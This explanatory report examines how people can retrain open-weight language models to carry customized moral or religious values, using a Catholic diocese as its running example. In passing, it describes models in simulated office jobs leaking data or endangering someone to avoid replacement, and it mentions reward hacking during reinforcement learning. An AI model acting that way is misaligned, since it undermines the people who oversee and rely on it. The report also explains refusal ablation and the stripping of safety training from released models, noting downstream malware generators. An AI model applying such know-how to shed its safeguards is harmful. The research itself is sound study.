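# Prospects for customizing the values of open-weight AI models as they grow more capable

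## What does it mean to customize the values of an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters other people can download, run and modify, even if its developer doesn't publish the data and code behind it. Customizing its values means changing its character and the moral, political or cultural judgments it expresses, rather than its knowledge or skills. For example, a law firm that retrains a model on its old contracts adds knowledge, while a church that retrains the same model to stop treating a marriage vow as one option among several changes its values.

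People want to customize a model's values mainly because a few companies build the most popular assistants, and each company decides how its assistant handles euthanasia, the status of Taiwan or a quarrel with a parent. Competition has not produced much variety, at least on one measurement. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit and had them choose between actions that each expressed a different value. The value profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher. The models' average profile was also very close to that of 47 American participants, but the participants differed widely from one another, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Someone whose values were far from the average would have found no better match by switching among the ten models.

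Religious communities have been quick to object. *Catholic AI* (Shiner, 2026) quotes Cardinal Michael Czerny, president of the Vatican's commission on artificial intelligence, who calls technologies "products marked by those who develop them". Catholic Standard's *Brothers behind Acutis AI urge Catholics to innovate* describes how Peter and Thomas Cooney founded a service that answers from Catholic teaching instead of the ethical frameworks behind many mainstream systems. AI executives now seek input from faith leaders, according to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026). Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* covers meetings between religious thinkers and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but points out that nothing guarantees the company will act on what it heard.

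Suppose a Catholic diocese wants to build an assistant that reasons from Catholic moral teaching when a parishioner brings it a hard decision. The diocese would almost certainly start from a model that someone else built.

### What a downloader can do

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces for a given input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. It avoids "open-source" because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code, which are needed to rebuild the model from scratch. The diocese only needs to change the model, and the weights matter most for that.

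Most users never handle a model's weights. They use the model through an app or an API, a connection for sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back. An API customer can attach standing instructions to every conversation, and some developers sell a restricted form of fine-tuning. But the developer keeps the weights, writes the usage rules, and can change or retire the model when it chooses. Someone who downloads the weights can train the model further on any material, edit its internals, run it on private machines without the developer's filters, and keep one version unchanged for years. They can also publish the result as a derivative, a modified version of a released model. Rhema, which makes a Bible app, did this with Google's small Gemma 4 model, and its *Introducing BibleAI* offers the weights to anyone who wants to run them locally or train them further. Licences set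 limits on such uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce them, citing allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

If a diocese only wants good answers today, it can apparently get most of what it needs by giving a rented model a page of text, without holding the weights. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models counsel believers in line with the believer's own tradition, on a scale from −1 to +1, after the user has argued back once. In Catholic and Sunni Muslim scenarios, the models averaged −0.03 when the user did not mention a faith. One line identifying the user as a practising believer raised the average to +0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to +0.71. With the guide, the two best models reached +0.93. Two language models did all the scoring, so the exact figures should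 be treated with some caution.

A diocese that rents a model could not get any assurance that the model will behave the same way next year, or that the developer will keep permitting the use. The page-long guide also works less well on some of the models a diocese could own. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged only +0.37 across all eight traditions in the test even with the guide, which is lower than the two best models scored with no information about the user. Retraining therefore has more to offer an owner of that model.

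### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and all of them adjust the same weights.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the training text. The developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous corpus. This is how the model gains its knowledge and its ability to write in many voices. The resulting model, called the base checkpoint, continues text instead of answering questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models already represent several distinct kinds of moral concern, which later training rearranges but does not create.

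Post-training is everything after pretraining that shapes how the model answers, reasons and behaves. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers for the model to imitate, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant with a recognizable manner. Communities can write these examples too. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) trained on requests for a reaction or commentary paired with real posts by members of a community.

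Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. This changes which of its many possible answers the model gives by default. The diocese might pair a reply that treats Sunday Mass as an obligation with one that describes it as something some people find helpful.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a judge or an automatic check scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This changes how the model works through a problem as well as how the final answer reads. Developers rely heavily on RL for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

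Each stage of training changes the same weights, so a model's politeness or censorship is part of the model itself, not a layer on top of a neutral one, as is commonly assumed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The downloaded model runs without those filters but still refuses or recites the party line, because post-training also put that behaviour into the weights. Outside groups then changed the behaviour by modifying the weights, in one case by training R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions and in another by removing the parameters most closely tied to censorship. Both methods reportedly kept most of the model's ability. This is re-alignment, meaning post-training by someone other than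 the developer to replace some of the developer's value choices. It is harder to determine how much of a model's values each stage sets, and therefore how much re-alignment can change.

### Refusals, opinions and outlook

The R1 projects mostly targeted refusals. Changing what a model refuses is one of three quite different things people mean by changing its values, and the diocese would be disappointed if it bought the wrong kind of change.

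Kadous and colleagues describe a case that separates them well. A man is dying of pancreatic cancer in a place where assisted dying is legal. His child, who holds the medical proxy and is the only sibling who is still a practising Catholic, has to give the family an answer by Friday and asks an AI assistant for help. The Catechism rules out euthanasia, but that does not mean the father must suffer. Good Catholic counsel would steer the family towards hospice and palliative care and support the child through the decision.

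One way to customize a model is to remove its refusals. The usual technique is refusal ablation, which hobbyists call "abliteration". It involves finding the internal signal associated with declining requests and editing the weights to weaken it. A diocese might want this if the original model refused to discuss, say, a harsh passage of scripture. It wouldn't help at the deathbed, where the original model already answered but gave secular advice; an ablated model would give the same kind of advice with fewer hesitations. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) tested ablated models on questions about Taiwan. One American model had refused only once in 243 answers, and after the edit its answers still differed by Chinese script as much as before, though the edit was incomplete and a thorough one might have done more. In a Qwen model, ablation also removed much of the pro-Beijing behaviour, probably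 because the developer had trained the refusals and the slogans together. Removing refusals can therefore change the content of a model's answers, but not reliably. It can also affect unrelated behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found shifts in unrelated decisions, in directions that partly depended on the model.

Changing a model's stated opinions goes further. The diocese could fine-tune on several thousand questions and answers from the Catechism, and the model would then report the Church's position on euthanasia when asked. This is easy to test but also easy to mistake for a change in values, because models' professed values predict their choices poorly. Huang and colleagues gave their ten models a standard values questionnaire alongside the Reddit dilemmas and found a correlation of only 0.32 between the results, compared with 0.41 for people. The reasons a model gives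 for its choices aren't conclusive evidence of its values either. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between options that differed on four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, and fitted a statistical model that predicted new choices about 80% of the time. The attribute a language model named as decisive matched the one that best explained its choice only 61% of the time.

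A model's style can mislead in the same way. The hobbyist pleyva2004 trained a small model, *scholastic-llm SFT-v2*, to write like a medieval theologian, with citations, and warns that it is not a reliable source of doctrine.

The third change, which is the one the diocese wants, gives the model a consistent outlook that guides its decisions. One sign of such an outlook is that the model keeps it when a user challenges it. In the deathbed case, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, was given a one-line note that the user was a practising Catholic. Its first answer was excellent by Catholic standards and scored +1. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside and say what was sensible, it answered that the father's choice of assisted death should carry great weight if certain secular criteria were met, and its score fell to −1.

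An outlook should also affect a model's responses when nobody raises a moral question. In another of the Catholic scenarios, a bereaved woman asks for help reworking her budget to pay for weekly sessions with a medium, a practice the Catechism condemns by name. With no mention of her religion, Qwen3-235B drew up the budget table and included a line for the sessions. A model with a Catholic outlook would raise the problem, while one that only had Catholic opinions might condemn mediums when asked but still fill in the table.

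*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed public method for training a character into a model. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing the character. A larger model answers a set of prompts in that character, the model being trained answers the same prompts without it, and preference optimization pushes the second model's answers towards the first's. The trained model then writes thousands of reflections on its own character and holds conversations with itself, and supervised fine-tuning on this text fills in details that the constitution left out. To check the result, the researchers looked at which traits the models chose to display instead of asking them what they valued. The average correlation between three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after they were trained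 on the same characters. The new characters also held up better against attempts to break them than characters produced by instructions or by activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations while it runs.

That is encouraging, but the models were small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the eleven characters were defined by their manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. A moral tradition also has content, including rulings that the user may not want to hear.

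Tim Hwang of the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence tried something closer to the diocese's project. He used RL to train Qwen3.5-27B, with another model scoring its reasoning against a single question, such as whether it reflected the moral depth of Christian tradition. christian-machine-intelligence's *RLCF ICMI-018 LoRA Adapters*, the release page for the trained models, reports results on 450 unseen scenarios from a benchmark of virtuous choice. The average gain was between 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the question. For one question, repeated runs ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of nearly 8. The training had some effect, but it is not yet a dependable way to give a model Christian values.

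### Four conditions

Whatever method the diocese picks, customizing the model depends on four conditions. Someone has to release the weights of a capable model. Downloaders have to be able to modify those weights without ruining the model or being blocked by a tamper-resistant safeguard, a protection designed to withstand modification. The diocese has to be able to afford the work. It also needs somewhere to host the result and a way to share it with parishes.

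Each of these conditions is necessary, so strength in one does not make up for failure in another. Cheap training is useless if the developer never releases the model. A released model is little help if its values are hard to change, or if only a company with a data centre can run it. A diocese that overcomes all these problems can still find that no platform will carry its model.

These conditions apply to each model separately, however, so customization can become impractical for frontier models while remaining practical for less advanced ones. As Özcan and colleagues stress, nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. If a developer keeps its next model private or hardens it against modification, copies of its last one are unaffected. Smaller models are also much cheaper to customize. The maker of *scholastic llm dpo v3* ran preference optimization on a model of 7.6 billion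 parameters with 50 pairs of answers on one Apple computer. Hwang's runs, on a model more than three times as large, used a machine with six consumer graphics cards, and each produced an adapter (a small set of extra weights that sits alongside the original ones) of about 319 megabytes. Parishes can share files of that size with each other without any platform's consent.

The diocese would therefore probably always have a model it could customize. It is less certain that parishioners would use it. An older model may explain Church teaching on end-of-life care well, but if it is much less capable at everything else, people will take their questions to the stronger assistant they already use for work, and get answers shaped by its developer's values.

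This same access worries critics of open weights. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, and each had been repackaged 2.4 times on average. Downstream uses include malware generators. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something else, as a diocese might. They propose that developers open a model's weights only after a rigorous assessment shows that the risks are manageable. Such a rule would be aimed at dangers like cyberattacks and pathogens, but it would also keep the diocese from downloading any model that failed the assessment.

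## Which stage of training sets a model's values, and does it matter whether the base checkpoint is released?

Supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, seems to set most of the opinions a model expresses. It is also the simplest stage for an outsider to repeat, which should encourage the diocese. The best starting point is less clear. The diocese could fine-tune a finished assistant that already has its developer's values, or build its own assistant from the base checkpoint, if the developer published one.

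### Where a model's stances come from

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues post-trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) and tested them every 100 to 500 steps. The test measured stated opinions rather than choices in dilemmas. It had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics including immigration, abortion, the death penalty and religion. At every checkpoint the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The researchers averaged these estimates into a profile for each topic. Two of them checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments by hand and found 92% agreement.

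The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of two popular public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca contains invented tasks with answers from another OpenAI model. Both datasets are used to teach models to follow instructions and aren't meant to teach values, but they did. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the shift in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

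The models had picked up the leanings of their training data. Of the conversations that touched on the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusal-style responses rather than carefully balanced answers. A diocese that started from a base model to avoid another company's habits, then used WildChat to teach it to chat, would therefore give it GPT-3.5's habit of declining to take a position.

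Something similar seems to hold for much larger models. A Google DeepMind team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as RL. The two sets behaved almost identically on tests of refusal, cheating on coding tasks and conduct in ethical dilemmas. The team warns against extending the result to other model families, and it measured safety, not political or religious outlook.

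Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that deleting fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the trained model. If moral outlook works the same way, the diocese will have to write the answers it wants about marriage rather than just delete the secular ones from a public dataset.

### Why preference data usually changes so little

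Bhatia and colleagues next ran preference optimization on their fine-tuned models, using two standard datasets and three algorithms. The stances mostly stayed where fine-tuning had left them. On abortion, for example, no stance moved by more than 13 points in the main comparison. One algorithm raised support for climate action by 27 points, so the researchers' phrase "minimal to no" drift is a little strong. But the shifts were generally small, because of the data.

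Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used algorithm, shows why. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training tries to reduce this quantity:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this stage began, the constant $\beta$ scales the comparison, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Training pushes anything the two answers share up in one and down in the other, so the effects roughly cancel out.

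In most pairs in the standard preference datasets, the two answers differ in length, tone or style but take nearly the same stance. For example, if both answers to a question about Sunday Mass treat attendance as optional and the preferred one is just better organized, the model will learn to organize its answers without changing the stance it takes on attendance.

To test this explanation, the researchers built pairs of answers that differed sharply in stance. For each of 9,453 prompts, a larger Qwen model wrote one answer supporting the value in question and one opposing it. The researchers trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. DPO now had large effects. The table shows some of the changes, in percentage points, for the smallest Llama after fine-tuning on WildChat.

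| Topic | Rise in support when training preferred support | Rise in opposition when training preferred opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 84 | 90 |
| Immigration | 53 | 46 |
| Religion and spirituality | 43 | 38 |
| Death penalty | 30 | 81 |
| Family and relationships | 21 | 20 |

The weak result on family values would worry a diocese, but it may come partly from how the values were measured. The judge had to decide whether an answer supported "family and relationship values". The opposing answers defended traditional family structures, so they arguably supported those values too.

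The Llama model in the table also started out mostly neutral, so these results mostly show a model acquiring an opinion rather than losing one it already had. Bhatia and colleagues report that in models that had learned supportive stances from Alpaca, opposition to abortion rose by 68 points and support fell by 46. However, they print identical changes for the Llama and Qwen versions on every topic, so one set must be a mistake.

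The choice of algorithm also matters. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL method that penalizes the model for straying from its starting point, barely shifted the neutral Llama's values, even with the sharply contrasting pairs. Loosening the penalty allowed larger shifts. A third method, SimPO, stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers once it reaches a fixed margin, and its effects mostly fell between those of PPO and DPO. The diocese would do best to set the model's outlook with example answers first, and then use DPO with pairs that disagree about the moral question itself.

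### Training one value moves others

All of this concerns one topic at a time, but a moral outlook has many parts. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies how training on one value changes a model's adherence to others. The experiments start from four base checkpoints, Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 8 and 30 billion. They use 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Typical values are giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and keeping quiet about personal political opinions.

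For each value, they generated 5,000 prompts, collected answers that followed the value, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each base model on those answers. They also ran DPO for 49 of the values, with 4,000 preference pairs per value. Before those runs, they taught the base models to follow instructions, using about 20,000 examples from which another model had removed anything relevant to the 66 values.

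The test used 11,188 scenarios in which acting on one value conflicts with acting on another. If a base model acted on a value in 40% of the relevant conflicts and the trained copy did so in 70%, the score would be 0.5, because training closed half the gap between 40% and 100%. The score is negative if the trained model acts on the value less often than the base model, and −1 if it never does. Both methods consistently moved models towards the targeted value.

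Training on one value also moved others, and the values' wording barely predicted which ones. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how far training on one affected the other. A measure based on the model's internal activations, taken while it gave answers for and against each value, reached 0.45. A diocese that trains a model to defer to Church teaching therefore can't tell from the Catechism whether the model will also become less willing to admit uncertainty, or worse at explaining other people's views fairly. The diocese would have to test for such changes after training.

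Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. The models' behaviour under pressure was more consistent with their values when those values had similar internal representations (correlation 0.43). Training on a moral tradition whose teachings fit together closely might therefore work better, although the study covered rules of conduct for an assistant and no religious tradition.

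### Teaching values through documents

An alternative is to train the model on reports, articles and discussions about the values before training it on any example conversations. This is called mid-training because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model is trained on these documents the same way it was trained on web text.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama base model on different sets of documents. One set explained a list of cheese preferences as a result of valuing affordability, and the other explained the same preferences as a result of attachment to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the preferences alone, such as favouring cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy tended to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

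Example answers often don't make clear the reasons behind them. A model trained to tell people to attend Mass could be learning that Mass is a religious obligation or that routines are healthy. Training it on documents that explain the reasons might determine which it learns.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, placing models in simulated office jobs where they could leak data or endanger someone to avoid being replaced. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of these examples, though, fine-tuning alone did as well on the second model.

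Researchers disagree about whether values taught through documents last. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. In one version, stories and articles in which AI systems behave well replaced or supplemented about 1% of the training text. Before post-training, this version chose the misaligned option in 9% of test questions, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. After both went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the rates were 9% and 34% when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training produced most of the benefit.

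Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) got a much less durable result in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, using either about 2,500 documents or a similar number of questions and answers. On a 26-question test, the document version scored 76.8% and the question-and-answer version 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which is no real difference. The document version's initial advantage is also hard to interpret, because it had trained on about 27 times as much relevant text.

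Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded because they trained a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced the compassion scores when Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from the base version of Llama in another experiment. The difference in scale seems at least as likely to matter, since Tice and colleagues used billions of tokens of synthetic text and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a few million.

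Heavy reasoning training may weaken the effect further. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about badly behaved AI, using about 340 million tokens from the collection that Tice and colleagues had published. They then trained both copies to reason about mathematics and code. The expected difference between the copies shrank but remained on questions close to the documents, and it disappeared on average in realistic tasks where the model acted as an agent. On one chat test, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

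So the diocese could reasonably use documents to teach the reasons behind Catholic teaching, but it should follow them with example conversations and test the result after every later round of training. A model can know the doctrine without reliably following it. When a team at Google DeepMind tried the method on Gemini 3 Flash, the early versions could list the intended traits well before they reliably showed them in conversation.

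### Do models drift back to their pretrained behaviour?

This fading fits a broader claim that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency "elasticity" and derives it by treating a language model as a way of compressing its training data. On this view, training on a little new data changes the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more. Because the alignment dataset is much smaller than the pretraining dataset, further training damages alignment far more than it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

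Their main experiment fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on the most examples of the first kind lost the behaviour fastest at first, but the decline then slowed and levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest they tested (7 billion parameters), and in models with more pretraining.

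"Drift" is a slightly misleading word for this finding, which concerns what happens when someone trains a model again. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so a finished Catholic model would not turn secular as a parish used it. The experiments retrained models in the opposite direction on sentiment and safety, so they offer only indirect evidence about moral or political outlook.

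Later work suggests that the pull isn't always towards pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how each step of supervised fine-tuning changes the chance of a desired answer. In its simplest form, the part that comes from the model's own current behaviour is:

$$-p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_i b_i^2$$

Here $p$ is the current chance of a desired answer, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of each possible next token within desired and undesired answers. The sums are large when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. If the model almost always gives the desired answer, the negative term dominates and pulls the model away from that answer. The pull is toward the desired answer if the model almost never gives it. A strong lean in either direction is therefore easier to reverse, especially if the model learned it from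 similar-sounding examples.

The diocese should therefore vary its examples, because a thousand near-copies of the same Catechism answer would produce a more fragile change. If a later update damages the model's new values, restoring them should take less training than instilling them did. Huang, Chen and Dong found that models relearned a behaviour faster than they had first learned it, even when they had mostly stopped showing it. Presumably the original developer's values could also come back quickly if later training data resembled the developer's.

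### Starting from the base or from the finished model

Someone who starts from a finished assistant has to overcome its existing refusals, opinions and manner. Starting from the base checkpoint avoids that work, but they then have to teach the model to follow instructions, keep track of a conversation, call tools and, if users expect it, reason at length. The base has only rudimentary forms of these skills, which the developer's post-training built up in the finished model.

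How much rebuilding this takes depends on what the assistant is for. Liu and colleagues used about 20,000 examples to train models to follow instructions well enough for their experiments. Tice and colleagues, who wanted something closer to a normal assistant, used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs on a model with only 6.9 billion parameters. Neither group tried to reproduce the long reasoning that users of current models are used to. A diocese could probably teach a small base model to answer questions about doctrine, but it would struggle to match the developer's work on everything else, even with a published training recipe.

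The strongest practical argument for releasing the base checkpoint comes from mid-training. The Google DeepMind team working on Gemini 3 Flash spent many weeks getting poor results from training on documents, which often severely reduced the model's abilities. The team thinks starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because training a finished model on documents could erase its chat skills. In some tests, the researchers had trouble telling whether a model was declining to use a tool on principle or had forgotten how. Mixing ordinary fine-tuning data with the new examples also helped. But Google could rerun its own chat training afterwards, while an outsider usually doesn't have the developer's data to do the same.

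For most purposes, then, the finished model looks like the better place to start. Groups have changed finished models without returning to the base, for example to remove censorship from DeepSeek-R1. *Value Drifts* shows fine-tuning setting values in models that began as base checkpoints, but it didn't compare them with finished assistants fine-tuned on the same data, so it doesn't show that the base is a better start. A base checkpoint is more valuable to someone who wants to instil a whole outlook through documents, or who can't get rid of a developer's habits any other way.

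Base checkpoints don't offer a clean start. One argument for this is that recent ones have already been trained on a good deal of synthetic and assistant-style text. The ordinary models that Tice and colleagues trained on web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding about 1% synthetic text lowered it to 9%. A developer that adds a little similar text near the end of pretraining could shift the values of the checkpoint it later publishes as a "base", and people who download it might never know.

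Later fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove such differences either. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models whose pretraining data followed different schedules. After fine-tuning on aligned examples, all the models wrote well-behaved answers, but they still responded differently to prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour.

A base model may still be easier to change than a finished assistant because, although it has leanings, no developer has yet trained it to stick to a particular set of answers. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, base models took on the stances of a new dataset within a small part of training, and Liu and colleagues moved all four of their base models towards the chosen values. This advantage would be smaller if the pretraining data included many chatbot conversations. The diocese could check by asking the base model its test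 questions before spending money on training.

Not every developer offers the choice. The table shows whether the developers of some major 2025 releases published a base checkpoint with them.

| Release | Base checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | Yes |
| Qwen3, sizes up to 14B and the 30B-A3B model (Alibaba) | Yes |
| Qwen3, 32B and 235B-A22B (Alibaba) | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Yes |
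| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (Meta) | Yes |
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B (OpenAI) | No |

Developers may release the base checkpoint for some sizes of a model family but not others, so anyone choosing a newer model needs to check the exact size they plan to use. Qwen3-235B, which counselled believers poorly even with a page of guidance, has no published base. The gpt-oss models are harder to customize because OpenAI released them only as finished reasoning models. Anyone who wants to change their values has to do so without losing the reasoning ability that makes them useful.

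## Can a reasoning model's values be changed without damaging its reasoning?

A reasoning model's values can probably be changed without damaging its reasoning, as long as the new training examples contain reasoning that resembles the model's own. The main large-scale test is a 2025 project that retrained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to discuss topics that the Chinese government censors. The retrained model reportedly lost about one point on a mathematics competition and almost nothing on other benchmarks. But fine-tuning a smaller reasoning model on 1,000 badly suited examples halved its average score. Getting a model to stop reciting a party line is also a much narrower change than giving it the Catholic outlook the diocese wants.

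### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek described the training in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), other developers copied the method, including Alibaba for its larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi for MiMo.

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. It took the base checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose model, and applied RL without first showing it any example answers. The tasks were problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and the program rewarded attempts that were correct and in the right format. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

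$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Training makes an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. Suppose a correct attempt gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Then $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one.

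R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To make R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the base checkpoint and trained in four stages:

1. Initial SFT. DeepSeek collected thousands of worked solutions, largely from R1-Zero, rewrote them in a readable first-person style, and trained the base checkpoint to imitate them.
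2. RL on checkable tasks. This worked as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
3. Fresh SFT. The model from stage 2 wrote solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 of them. It added about 200,000 general examples, such as writing tasks and factual questions, some of which came from V3's own training data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that this stage started again from the base checkpoint, not from the model that stage 2 had produced.
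4. Final RL. This ran for 1,700 steps. In the last 400, DeepSeek added general requests, with answers scored by reward models (models trained to rate helpfulness and safety).

DeepSeek published scores for each stage. R1-Zero is a separate model, so the drop in scores after its row doesn't show a model losing its skills.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | ArenaHard (open-ended requests) |
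|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after initial SFT | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 after RL on checkable tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 after fresh SFT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

The model gained only part of R1-Zero's mathematical skill from imitating a few thousand solutions, but all of it from imitating several hundred thousand. DeepSeek discarded the stage 2 weights, kept only the text that the model had written, and still got a strong reasoner. So imitation doesn't inherently ruin reasoning. The quantity and quality of the reasoning in the examples seem to matter much more.

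Training on general behaviour was a small part of the process. By DeepSeek's figures, general examples made up 22% of the set used in stage 3 but only about 6% of its text, because they were much shorter than the mathematics and coding examples. DeepSeek used the reward models only for the last 400 steps because it found that longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers.

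That should concern a diocese that hopes to use RL, because no program can check whether advice to a grieving family is good Catholic counsel, so another model would have to judge it. There is also a problem with the formula above. If all 16 attempts at a question are equally secular, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. The diocese would first have to supply example answers so that some attempts are better than others.

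### Why new answers need matching reasoning

Training examples for an ordinary assistant consist of questions and answers. For a reasoning model, they also need to include the reasoning that leads to each answer, and a diocese that wants to customize a model is unlikely to have this written down. The Catechism gives the Church's conclusions and some of the arguments for them, but it doesn't show someone thinking through a parishioner's problem, noticing a mistake and trying again.

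The easy way to write training examples for a reasoning model is to include a short stock passage of reasoning, or none. Huang, Hu and colleagues tested the effect of short stock reasoning in *Safety Tax* (2025). They fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples each time. One set had a short, fixed passage of reasoning before each refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning written by a version of DeepSeek-R1.

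The main model, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4 on three tests of mathematics and science before the fine-tuning, 56.3 after fine-tuning with the long reasoning, and 32.5 after fine-tuning with the short reasoning. The ordinary assistant that s1.1's makers started from scored 40.8, so fine-tuning with the short reasoning more than wiped out the benefit of the reasoning training.

The table gives all three models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the share of harmful requests each model answered harmfully. All figures are percentages.

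| Model | GPQA: before, short, long | Harmful answers: before, short, long |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6, 35.4, 51.5 | 60.4, 0.8, 30.8 |
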